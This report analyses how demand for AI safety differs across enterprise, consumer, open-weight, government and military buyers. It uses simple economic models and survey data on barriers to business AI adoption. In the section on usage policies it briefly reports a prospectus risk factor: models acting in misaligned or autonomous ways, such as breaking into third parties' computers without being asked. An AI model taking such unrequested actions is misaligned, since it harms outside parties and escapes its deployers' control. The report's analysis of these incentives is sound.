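# How Demand for AI Safety Differs Across Enterprise, Consumer, Open-Weight, Government and Military Markets

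## Five kinds of AI buyer and what safety means in a sale

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, train large AI models and sell access to them. A company that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that puts the model to use is a deployer. Customers include banks with compliance departments, individuals who pay a monthly fee, government ministries and armies. A buyer segment is a group of customers with similar needs, and this report divides the market for AI models into five: enterprise, consumer, open-weight, civil government and military.

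Almost every buyer wants the product to be safe in some sense, but the senses differ enough that a developer can completely satisfy one segment while doing nothing for another, or for people who never bought anything. Researchers, foundations and regulators who want their effort to make a difference therefore have a practical reason to ask which kinds of safety the market will deliver by itself.

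### One purchase from each segment

JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, is an enterprise buyer. By November 2026 it had agreed a partnership for OpenAI to supply it with AI services, including specialised cybersecurity models, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A bank that licenses an assistant for its staff will want to know where the supplier stores staff questions, who can read them, and whether the bank can later show an examiner what the assistant did.

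A consumer buys alone and quickly. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to investor figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A subscriber accepts the standard terms and judges the assistant mostly by whether it is pleasant and useful.

A buyer in the open-weight segment might be a programmer at a small software firm who downloads a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and runs the model on the firm's own machines. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change. The programmer often pays the model's developer nothing, and wants to be able to alter the model, keep it unchanged when the developer moves on to a newer one, and avoid sending data to anyone.

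A finance ministry that wants an AI assistant for its tax offices typically runs a tender, a formal invitation to bid with written requirements that every bidder must meet. These may cover where the servers are located, whether the answers favour a political party, and how easily the ministry could change supplier. An armed force buying a model for classified networks, which are kept apart from the public internet, wants a system that performs its task when needed, including under attack, without interference from the supplier. Military buyers call this mission assurance. The Pentagon's wish for such a system brought it into dispute with Anthropic.

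The segments overlap. A bank may run an open-weight model on its own servers, and a public hospital buys under government rules but shares many of a private company's concerns. The open-weight segment is defined by how the model is delivered, whoever the customer is.

### From one base model to five products

Developers do not build a separate model for each segment from scratch, mainly because of the cost. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, GlobalData, 2026). The other $6.5 billion included research and the training of new models. A company with these costs wants to sell each model as widely as it can. The trained model that several products share is called the base model. Anthropic's four tiers of Claude (Fable, Opus, Sonnet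 and Haiku) all power its chatbot, coding agent and office agent, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains.

After building a base model, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and decline some requests. Training a model to decline requests is one kind of safeguard, meaning a measure that stops or limits harmful use. The developer then adds others, usually filters that check inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and rules about who may have access.

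A product comes next. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus divides the company's products into a platform on which customers build their own applications, a coding agent named Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent that opens files and works through office tasks. A contract comes last, and it sets the price, how data is handled and what the customer may not do.

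Buyers often get a model through another company instead of directly from its developer. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud provider bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. This channel brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Some of what these buyers want, such as control over access or storage, may therefore depend more on the cloud provider than on the developer.

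The five segments go through these stages differently. A large bank can negotiate at the last stage, while a subscriber gets the standard product on standard terms. A ministry may insist that the model run in its own data centre. On a classified network, the developer may be unable to monitor anything unless the armed force allows it. A programmer who downloads the weights leaves the process almost immediately, because the filters, account monitoring and access rules all run on the developer's servers. The trained refusals remain in the downloaded model, but anyone able to retrain it can try to remove them. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see what the programmer does.

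A buyer can influence any of these stages, and the stage determines who else benefits. If a bank's complaints lead the developer to train the base model to invent fewer facts, every customer gets a more accurate model, including those who would never have paid for it. If the bank instead negotiates a clause requiring the supplier to delete the bank's data after a month, only the bank benefits.

### Safe for the buyer, for the user, for everyone else

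A safety property is any feature of a model or service that lowers the chance or size of some harm. Examples include a log of what the assistant did, a tested error rate, and a refusal, which is when a model declines to do what it is asked. Each reduces a particular harm to particular people, but the word "safe" doesn't specify which people.

When a bank gives its call-centre staff an AI assistant, the assistant is safe for the buyer if it does not leak account data, does not make promises the bank cannot keep, and leaves a record that will satisfy an examiner. Safety for the user depends on whether the assistant gives correct advice to the employee and, indirectly, to the customer on the line, and whether it manipulates or watches them in ways they would object to. The base model behind the assistant can also write a convincing fraudulent letter or help somebody break into a hospital's computers,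 and the victims of those crimes have no dealings with the bank or the developer. Harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller is called external harm.

These three kinds of safety can conflict. Detailed logs protect the bank but expose its staff. Refusing to write code that attacks a network protects strangers but annoys a security team that wants to test its own defences. A subscriber is both buyer and user, which removes one conflict, although people do not always choose what is good for them. But more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, according to figures in PYMNTS. OpenAI began showing advertisements in 2026, and when advertisers pay, the user and the customer are again different parties.

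Developers also try to limit harm through usage policies, the contract terms that say what customers may not do with a model. Enforcing them can be expensive. Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its policies brought in 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, and it cut them off in August, according to Grandhi. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, based on the nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Not all of that sum was given up to protect the public, because the violators probably included other AI laboratories that were training their own models on Claude's answers, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out, and banning that practice protects Anthropic from competitors.

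A usage policy is also limited because it binds customers but not the model. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including harmful actions that no user had directed. When a model breaks into a third party's computers without being asked, no customer has violated any terms, and the people harmed had no part in the sale.

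### How much each segment pays

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq in November, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, all from metered use and subscriptions and none from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

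The breakdowns that reporters and analysts drew from the prospectus sort this money by how customers pay, how much they spend and where they buy, rather than by segment. Usage-based billing made up 80% of first-half revenue, according to Grandhi. Before the filing appeared, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had put enterprise at roughly 80%. The two figures measure different things, because a company can buy subscriptions for its staff and a hobbyist can pay by the token, the small unit of text used to meter developers' use.

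Account size is a better guide. Nearly 12,000 customers spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and they provided 74% of first-half revenue. Hardly any individuals spend that much on a chatbot, so organisations must account for at least about three quarters of revenue. That leaves at most a quarter, about $4.2 billion over the six months, for consumers, and much of that will come from small firms.

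Revenue is also concentrated. The five largest customers supplied about 25% of it in the first nine months of the year, though none supplied more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Enterprise users who do not write code spend under $75 a month each on average, by Rijo's account, which suggests that software development makes up most of the large accounts' spending.

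At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from enterprises. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue now came from enterprise customers, months earlier than she had forecast, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that enterprise sales had overtaken consumer sales during the third quarter. But Friar described the business as roughly evenly split when she spoke in Dublin later in the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*.

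The statements are consistent if enterprise revenue is only slightly larger than consumer revenue. All of them are executives' remarks, which are less reliable than a prospectus, and OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027. If its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion were split evenly, consumers would have paid about $5 billion in three months. That is more than consumers could have paid Anthropic in six months, so the two companies have quite different reasons to care what subscribers like.

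Neither set of figures separates out governments or armed forces, whose spending is presumably included in the enterprise and usage-based totals. Open-weight users bring in almost no revenue, but Grandhi says that open-weight models that are closing the gap with the leading closed ones put pressure on what Anthropic can charge. Revenue is thus a fair measure of how much a developer stands to lose if enterprise or consumer buyers leave. It is a poor measure for the other three segments, partly because governments can pass laws even though they are small customers.

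### Would developers do it anyway?

Suppose that outside researchers spend two years on a method that keeps one company's confidential data from leaking into another company's answers. The method works, and the large developers adopt it. The researchers probably haven't made AI much safer. No bank would buy an assistant that leaked its clients' files, so the developers had a strong reason to solve the problem themselves and would likely have done so at about the same time.

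The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. The argument is that if buyers will pay for a safety property, developers will supply it to win the sale, so outside work on that property changes little. Some invented numbers show how far this can shift priorities. If developers have a 90% chance of solving the leak problem anyway, and outside work makes a solution certain, the gain is 10 percentage points. If they have a 5% chance of solving an equally serious problem that no customer pays for, and outside work raises that to 25%, the gain is 20 points, twice as much, even though the work still fails three times in four.

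Business customers probably have this kind of influence. Many of Anthropic's business customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use whenever a competitor improves. Among some 120,000 companies that use both developers' tools, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September, according to an analysis by the model marketplace OpenRouter, cited in Mint. Anthropic itself presents safety as a selling point. Rijo reports that the company tells investors that businesses choose Claude partly because it built the model to follow written rules about safety and honesty.

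The argument has two weaknesses. First, paying for safety does not always produce it, because a buyer who cannot tell a safe product from one that only looks safe may end up paying for the appearance of safety. The next section covers when money does buy safety. Second, developers do some things that no customer has paid for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Friar said that OpenAI was holding back its next model for more safety and alignment work (alignment means making a model do what its developers intend), although she added that this meant no major shift of computing power towards safety. A problem may therefore be solved without a paying customer, but the solution then depends on a developer's conscience or caution, or on the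 law.

The situation is worse where buyers dislike a property. Willingness to pay, the extra money or business a buyer gives for a feature, can be negative. The security team that runs into a refusal may switch to a supplier whose model complies, in which case a developer that keeps the refusal to protect strangers loses money. Developers then have a financial incentive to make the problem worse, and outside work has to overcome that incentive before it can achieve anything.

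## When a buyer's payment produces a safety property

Buyers pay for a safety property to avoid losses they would bear themselves, and only if they believe the property is present. The property can therefore earn roughly H × b × o from a market segment. H is the expected harm the property prevents in that segment, which is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing 10,000 gives an H of 100. The share of that harm the buyer bears is b, and observability, o, is how well the buyer can tell whether the property is present. Both b and o range from 0 to 1.

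A developer that cares only about sales adds up this figure across every segment that receives the property, and supplies the property if the total exceeds C, the cost of building and running it. Society gains whenever H exceeds C, no matter who bears the harm. The two tests can give opposite results, as two invented cases show.

Suppose that audit logs, which let a company reconstruct what its AI assistant did, prevent expected harm of 100. The company would have to pay for most of that harm, through fines, disputes and botched work, so b is 0.9. It can inspect the logs before it signs but cannot be certain they are complete, so o is 0.8. The logs earn 72 and cost 30, so the developer builds them.

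Now suppose the property is resistance to aiding mass-casualty misuse, such as making a biological weapon. The expected harm is 500, but any one group of customers would bear only about a hundredth of it, and customers have few ways to test the safeguard, so o is 0.3. The safeguard earns the developer 1.5 and costs 40. A developer motivated only by sales would not build it, though society would gain 460 if it did.

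| Invented case | H | b | o | C | Revenue | Built on sales alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 30 | 72 | Yes |
| Resistance to mass-casualty misuse | 500 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 40 | 1.5 | No |
| The same, if buyers could verify it perfectly | 500 | 0.01 | 1 | 40 | 5 | No |
| The same, if buyers bore 30% of the harm | 500 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40 | 45 | Yes |

Perfect testing would do little for the misuse safeguard, because buyers have almost no reason to want it. Making buyers bear just over a quarter of the harm, for example through legal liability, would be enough to get it built even if testing stayed poor. Inspection matters more for defects that hurt the buyer. If customers could barely check the audit logs (o = 0.2), the logs would earn only 18 and the developer would not build them. Better inspection alone would be enough to change that decision.

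The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, describes the same problem without algebra. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties. The report gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims bear the harm and it doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

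Several segments can also jointly fund a safety property that none would fund alone. If three segments would each pay 15 for a property that costs 40, their combined 45 covers it. This only works if the same work serves all three, as it does when the developer trains the property into the base model.

### How much of the payment reaches the developer

The property is worth H × b × o to buyers, but the developer may not collect all of that value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one model provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each offer customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not.

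In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm decides whether to do further safety training on its own data, then how much to produce. The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for an AI model that causes them fewer accidents.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its spending creates. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to spend more, but each negotiates its own fee and nobody collects a joint payment. In the invented example, a provider that kept half of the 72 would earn 36 and still build the logs, while one that kept 40% would earn 28.8 and would not.

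Another result favours large providers. Since every firm benefits from upstream safety training, the return on it grows with the number of firms, and with enough firms the provider may do all the safety work. These results are derived mathematically, not observed in real companies. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that firms know how much the provider has invested, so the model covers cases where buyers bear the harm and can see the safety property.

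### Properties that buyers would pay to avoid

A safety property can make a model less useful to buyers, as when a security team switches supplier because the model refuses its requests. Revenue is then H × b × o − A, where A is what buyers lose in usefulness. Willingness to pay is negative when A exceeds what they would pay for the protection.

Suppose the misuse safeguard annoys customers enough to lose the developer 10 in revenue (A = 10, an invented figure). The safeguard's effect on revenue then falls from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 8.5, on top of the 40 the developer spends on it. If outside researchers provide a finished safeguard for free, C drops to zero, but the developer still loses 8.5 by switching it on. Cheaper methods are therefore not enough for this kind of property. Researchers would also have to make the safeguard less irritating, for instance by having it block fewer legitimate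 requests, until A is below 1.5 or something other than sales makes up the difference.

There is some evidence that safety training makes a model less useful even when it refuses nothing. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) compares models with and without safety training in several languages. Where both had complied with a request, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled the reasons one answer was better. The most common reason was informativeness, which covers practical steps, examples and breadth. Correctness and clarity came next, and the pattern was similar across languages and model families. But these judgments came from a model rather than paying customers, who might never cancel a subscription over a difference that a grader notices when comparing two answers side by side.

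Caution can also take time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The sign of A can also differ between customers. A school may like the refusals that annoy the security team, which gives developers one reason to sell different versions to different buyers.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

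*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of low observability, explains why people who own good used cars tend not to sell them. The owner knows whether the car is good and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price.

Akerlof gives an example in which car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

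This suggests that multiplying by o is too generous, because poor observability can destroy a market, not just shrink it in proportion. Applied to AI, Akerlof's reasoning implies that a developer that spends heavily on a hidden property cannot charge more than a rival that only claims to have it, and so has a reason to stop spending. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) makes a related point about products built on top of models, such as AI legal assistants. Because customers struggle to judge the quality of these products, the firms selling them can compete less hard and may offer worse ones.

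The comparison with used cars is imperfect in some ways. A handful of well-known developers sell to the same customers repeatedly, whereas a car owner typically sells once to a stranger. A bank can also try out an assistant for months and count its mistakes. Akerlof lists institutions that arise to deal with the problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, who knows more about the product.

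*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. In one version of its setup, a user sees the rules by which several providers' models will converse, then picks the model that serves her best. Under the paper's assumptions, she does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. But she can see how each model will behave before she chooses, which Akerlof's buyers can't do. The result also concerns only the user's own interests, so a user who wanted help with a crime would be well served too.

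### Reputation and repeat purchase

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) showed that a firm may still cheat even if buyers who discover bad quality after paying immediately tell every other buyer. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns nothing extra, so it has no future profit to lose if it sells shoddy goods at the full price for one round and then leaves.

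A firm stays honest only if its price is far enough above its costs that the future profits it would lose by cheating outweigh the one-time gain. If the interest rate is 5% and customers buy once a year, one year's profit from cheating would have to be less than 21 times the yearly profit from honesty. Advertising and other spending that a firm cannot recover help reassure buyers, because a firm that planned to cheat would not make that money back. More frequent purchases also help, because customers can punish the firm sooner.

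This theory fits AI services fairly well where the buyer is the one harmed. Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at any time, so it would lose money quickly if it leaked their files. The theory also predicts that a price war would weaken the incentive to protect customers, since a developer with thin margins has less profit to lose when they leave. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* similarly concludes that lower prices for AI products can reduce quality, by reducing the return on fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

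Reputation works much less well for harm to people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the people who rely on that hospital can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. The model's paying customers got what they paid for, so they weren't cheated in Klein and Leffler's sense.

A developer can gain from a misuse safeguard that no customer would pay for, because one public incident can damage its whole brand. Klein and Leffler point out that buyers let down by one product may buy less of everything the firm sells. A bank that never asks its assistant about chemistry might still drop the developer after the model is used in a chemical attack, out of embarrassment or because it now doubts the developer's other claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an incident would cost the developer 3,000 in future profits and that the safeguard cuts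 the chance of one from 3% to 1%. The safeguard is then worth 60 to the developer, more than its cost of 40.

That calculation depends on people finding out whose model was involved. If they find out only half the time, the safeguard is worth 30 and the developer leaves it out. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot identify the maker of a bad product, the whole industry loses trade. A scandal that the public blames on "AI" would likewise hurt careful developers too. Fear of brand damage should therefore motivate developers more to prevent sudden, traceable disasters than to prevent slow harms such as a gradual rise in fraud. How strongly customers would punish a developer for harm done to strangers is an empirical question that these theories can't settle.

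### The customer who is about to leave

Even when buyers bear the harm and can see the property, a seller may base its choices on the preferences of unrepresentative buyers. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) studies a monopolist that chooses both quality and price. The price reflects what the product is worth to the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy at that price, but not how much other customers value quality.

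Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare formalize a version of this. Each buyer has a number θ between 0 and 1, higher for keener buyers, and values one unit of a product of quality s at v(s; θ). A seller that serves a fraction q of buyers can charge v(s; 1 − q), the most its least keen customer will pay. It raises quality until the extra cost per unit equals the extra value to that customer. A planner maximizing total benefit would raise quality until the extra cost per unit equals the average extra value across all customers served.

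In an invented example, a seller has ten customers and makes a profit of 40 on each. Lowering the error rate would cost the seller 5 per customer. Nine customers value the improvement at 8 each, and the tenth, who is close to leaving, values it at 2. The improvement is therefore worth 74 in total, more than its total cost of 50. But if the seller makes it and raises the price by 2, it keeps every customer and its profit falls from 400 to 370. If it raises the price by 8, it loses the tenth customer and makes 387. The seller earns more by leaving the error rate alone.

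For AI, this predicts that developers will respond most to customers who can easily switch to a competitor. These could be programmers who compare suppliers on price and speed, even though a hospital that has built its systems around one model has far more to lose from a mistake. But if the customers most likely to leave care most about safety, the seller will supply more of it than the average customer wants.

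The prediction is weaker where large customers negotiate their own contracts, because they can tell the supplier directly what a property is worth to them. It is also weaker where a seller can charge customers different prices, or where a competing developer builds a product for hospitals. Spence's argument covers only buyers, so a seller that perfectly served its average customer would still have no reason to protect anyone else.

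### Reasons other than sales

Developers also supply safety properties because of the law, the threat of lawsuits, pressure from their staff, or their own convictions. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise total spending on safety, and minimum standards never lower it, but he assumes perfect enforcement and warns that very strict rules could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. He contrasts his result with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak rules could backfire. Staff who are hard to replace can put pressure on a company by refusing to work on a product or resigning. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but some surely value it. Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether such measures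 work in the long run.

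## What surveys say keeps companies from using generative AI

A developer can only sell protection against harms that buyers fear for themselves. Surveys are the simplest way to find out what companies fear, and government statisticians in the United States and Europe now regularly ask companies why they don't use AI. Most of the questions cover AI in general, but the answers are largely about generative AI, which produces text, images or code in response to a prompt. Among British companies that use any AI, 85% use it to process or write text, according to *AI Adoption Research* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

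### American firms that see no use for AI

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest survey. It splits about 1.2 million employers into six panels and questions each panel every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, the survey included additional questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses answered them, a response rate of roughly 10% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

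About 18% of firms had used AI in a business function during the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share reached 19.8% by early May 2026. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and 39.7% in the information sector, which includes publishing and broadcasting, but only about 14% in retail. Older figures from the same survey are lower partly because the Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails.

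The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks businesses that don't expect to use AI in the next six months why not. Respondents can choose any number of ten listed reasons, as well as "other". In *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs*, an analysis of the answers by the online loan marketplace LendingTree, the most common reason was "not applicable to this business", at 61.6%. Another 22.0% cited a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, and 20.7% cited concerns about privacy or security. Only 6.9% chose cost, and 2.8% chose legal restrictions.

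About a fifth of the firms that answered this question worry about privacy or security, but they are a smaller share of all businesses. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 56.2% of American firms do not plan to use AI and another 22.2% are unsure. The questionnaire directs both groups to the question about reasons, but the published analyses describe only firms without plans. The worried firms are therefore between 12% and 16% of all businesses, depending on whether unsure firms answered it. Because firms could tick several boxes, some of the worried firms probably also said that AI did not apply to them, and better privacy would not have made those firms customers.

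### European firms that looked and did not buy

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, gets very different results. Among firms with at least 10 workers that had considered AI, 70.31% cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, and 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences. Another reason, concern about data protection and privacy, was cited by 52.72%, two and a half times the American figure. Only 17.79% said AI was not useful to them. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports these 2025 figures.

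But Europeans aren't necessarily more worried. These percentages cover only 11.1% of EU firms, according to the AI Council at BCCI. Eurostat's method leaves out firms that decided at once that AI had nothing to offer them, which removes most of the businesses that would have ticked "not applicable" in the American survey. Multiplying 52.72% by 11.1% gives about 6% of all EU firms, at most half the lower American estimate. That 6% is a minimum, because it leaves out firms whose privacy worries stopped them from even considering AI.

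The legal figures also differ because of the wording. The Census Bureau lists laws that "prevent or restrict" the use of AI as a possible reason for not using it, whereas Eurostat asks about a lack of legal clarity. A company can be unsure what the law requires without believing that it forbids anything. Euronews (2026) reported the European results alongside policymakers' efforts to simplify the rules on AI and data protection, so the wording of this question may matter politically.

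### British firms, with and without AI

Between February and May 2025, interviewers for the British study telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees and spoke to whoever was responsible for technology. About 16% of firms used AI, 5% planned to, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. Unlike the American and European statisticians, the interviewers asked every firm about barriers. Firms already using AI described what had held them back.

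Most firms (71%) had not identified a use for AI, and 60% lacked the skills or knowledge. Far fewer cited unclear regulation (28%), cost (23%) or ethical concerns (22%). The interviewers then asked firms to rate each barrier they had named. Ethical concerns ranked highest, with 80% of the firms that named them calling them significant, followed by cost at 76% and unclear regulation at 72%.

DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, but only 22% of firms had them. Of those firms, 80% rated the concerns a significant barrier, which is about 18% of all firms. The same calculation gives about 20% for regulation, 36% for skills and 44% for having no use for AI. In follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, the ethical concerns were mainly about jobs and about decisions such as hiring, where a small retailer wondered whether AI might be biased. These are external harms, since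 they fall on employees and applicants.

### Large companies that already use AI

Official surveys count every firm equally, so tiny businesses dominate them, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large accounts. Consultancies' surveys better represent those customers. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

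Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. One in five said that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their use of AI. That is three times the share of American non-users who cited cost, probably because companies usually learn what AI costs at scale only after they start using it.

The same applies to errors. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence from AI, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. Inaccuracy was the most common at 30%, ahead of cybersecurity at 10% and regulatory compliance at 8%. The table compares these results with the reasons given in the official surveys. A dash means the survey did not offer the reason as an option or the sources above give no figure for it.

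| Reason or problem | US firms not planning to use AI, 2025–26 | EU firms that considered AI but do not use it, 2025 | UK firms, including users, 2025 | Respondents reporting harm from AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable, or no use found | 62% | 18% | 71% | – |
| Inaccuracy | – | – | – | 30% |
| Security | 21%, combined with privacy | – | – | 10% |
| Privacy | 21%, combined with security | 53% | – | – |
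| Law and regulation | 3% | 54% | 28% | 8% |
| Cost | 7% | – | 23% | – |
| Skills or knowledge | 22% | 70% | 60% | – |
| Data problems | 5% | – | 21% | – |

### Why the answers disagree

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from whom the researchers asked. Users have seen the model make mistakes, while non-users can only report what they imagine would go wrong, and many have not thought about it for long.

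The results also depend on which reasons a survey lists, because people mostly choose from the options they are given. The British list has no option for inaccuracy, privacy or security, although businesses mentioned all three when interviewers let them talk freely. The American list has no option for inaccuracy either. The closest is that AI "is not a mature enough technology yet", which 13% of North Carolina's non-adopters chose, according to *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026). The official surveys therefore don't show that companies are unconcerned about errors.

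Sponsors may also have an interest in the result. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) links investment in responsible AI to greater value from the technology. The investment may produce that value, but successful companies could simply have more money for both AI and responsible AI. LendingTree arranges business loans and suggests them to readers who want to invest in AI, even though its own analysis shows that cost holds back few firms. Its numbers are still useful because the Census Bureau collected them. Government surveys aren't neutral either. When DSIT asked businesses what would help, they suggested government funding.

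The measured adoption rate depends on the survey method. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of firms actively used AI, compared with 18% in the Census survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows that weighting the Census figures by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as one with 10, raises the 18% to 32%. Adoption reaches 50–60% in the very largest information, professional services and finance firms. Size and sector therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Companies interested in AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. This could affect the Census figures too, since nine in ten businesses did not respond to the Census Bureau's AI questions.

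### What companies do despite their worries

Economists distinguish stated demand, what buyers say they want, from revealed demand, what their choices show. Companies have become fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025 more than 20% of American firms expected to be using it in six months, and slightly more than 21% were by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In the same paper, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI predicted what later happened in their industries less consistently. This suggests some caution about the reasons firms give for not using it.

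In McKinsey's trust survey, security and risk concerns were the top barrier to expanding the use of agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Yet Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The consultancy Deloitte found that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while 21% have a mature system for governing them. Security concerns may have slowed the rise, but these figures show that many companies will go ahead before they have dealt with those concerns.

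The British interviews had similar results. Businesses named data security and the accuracy of outputs as their most common challenges in using AI safely, but most said that their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed its use. Those who already used AI relied on people to catch mistakes. In the survey, 84% reported at least some human checking of outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Only a few of the businesses interviewed had a set procedure for checking, and a large firm in the group covering agriculture, manufacturing and energy said that its use of ChatGPT to save time required no oversight.

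Some employees may also adopt AI tools before their organisation does, as Smith suggests in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. In the American survey, 22.6% of firms said that employees used AI for work, while 17.9% said they used it in a business function. But this gap is weak evidence of unapproved use. The question about employees covers six months and the one about business functions covers two weeks, so a firm whose staff tried a chatbot in the autumn and gave it up would count only towards the larger figure. A business can also let its staff use AI without considering it part of a business function.

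Employees have a motive to use AI whatever the rules are. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that 61% of American workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had saved them at least an hour. The employee gets the saved time, while the employer bears most of the loss if confidential data leaks. A company that wants to protect its data therefore needs an approved tool good enough that staff prefer it to unapproved ones. This gives developers a reason to offer data protection without making the assistant less useful.

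There is much less evidence about why companies abandon AI. Only 3.2% of the American firms without plans to use it said that earlier use had failed to meet expectations, but probably few of them had tried it. Among companies that do use AI, the clearest measured limit is operating costs, which led one in five to restrict use. Even customers who like a safeguard could therefore resist it if it makes each answer more expensive.

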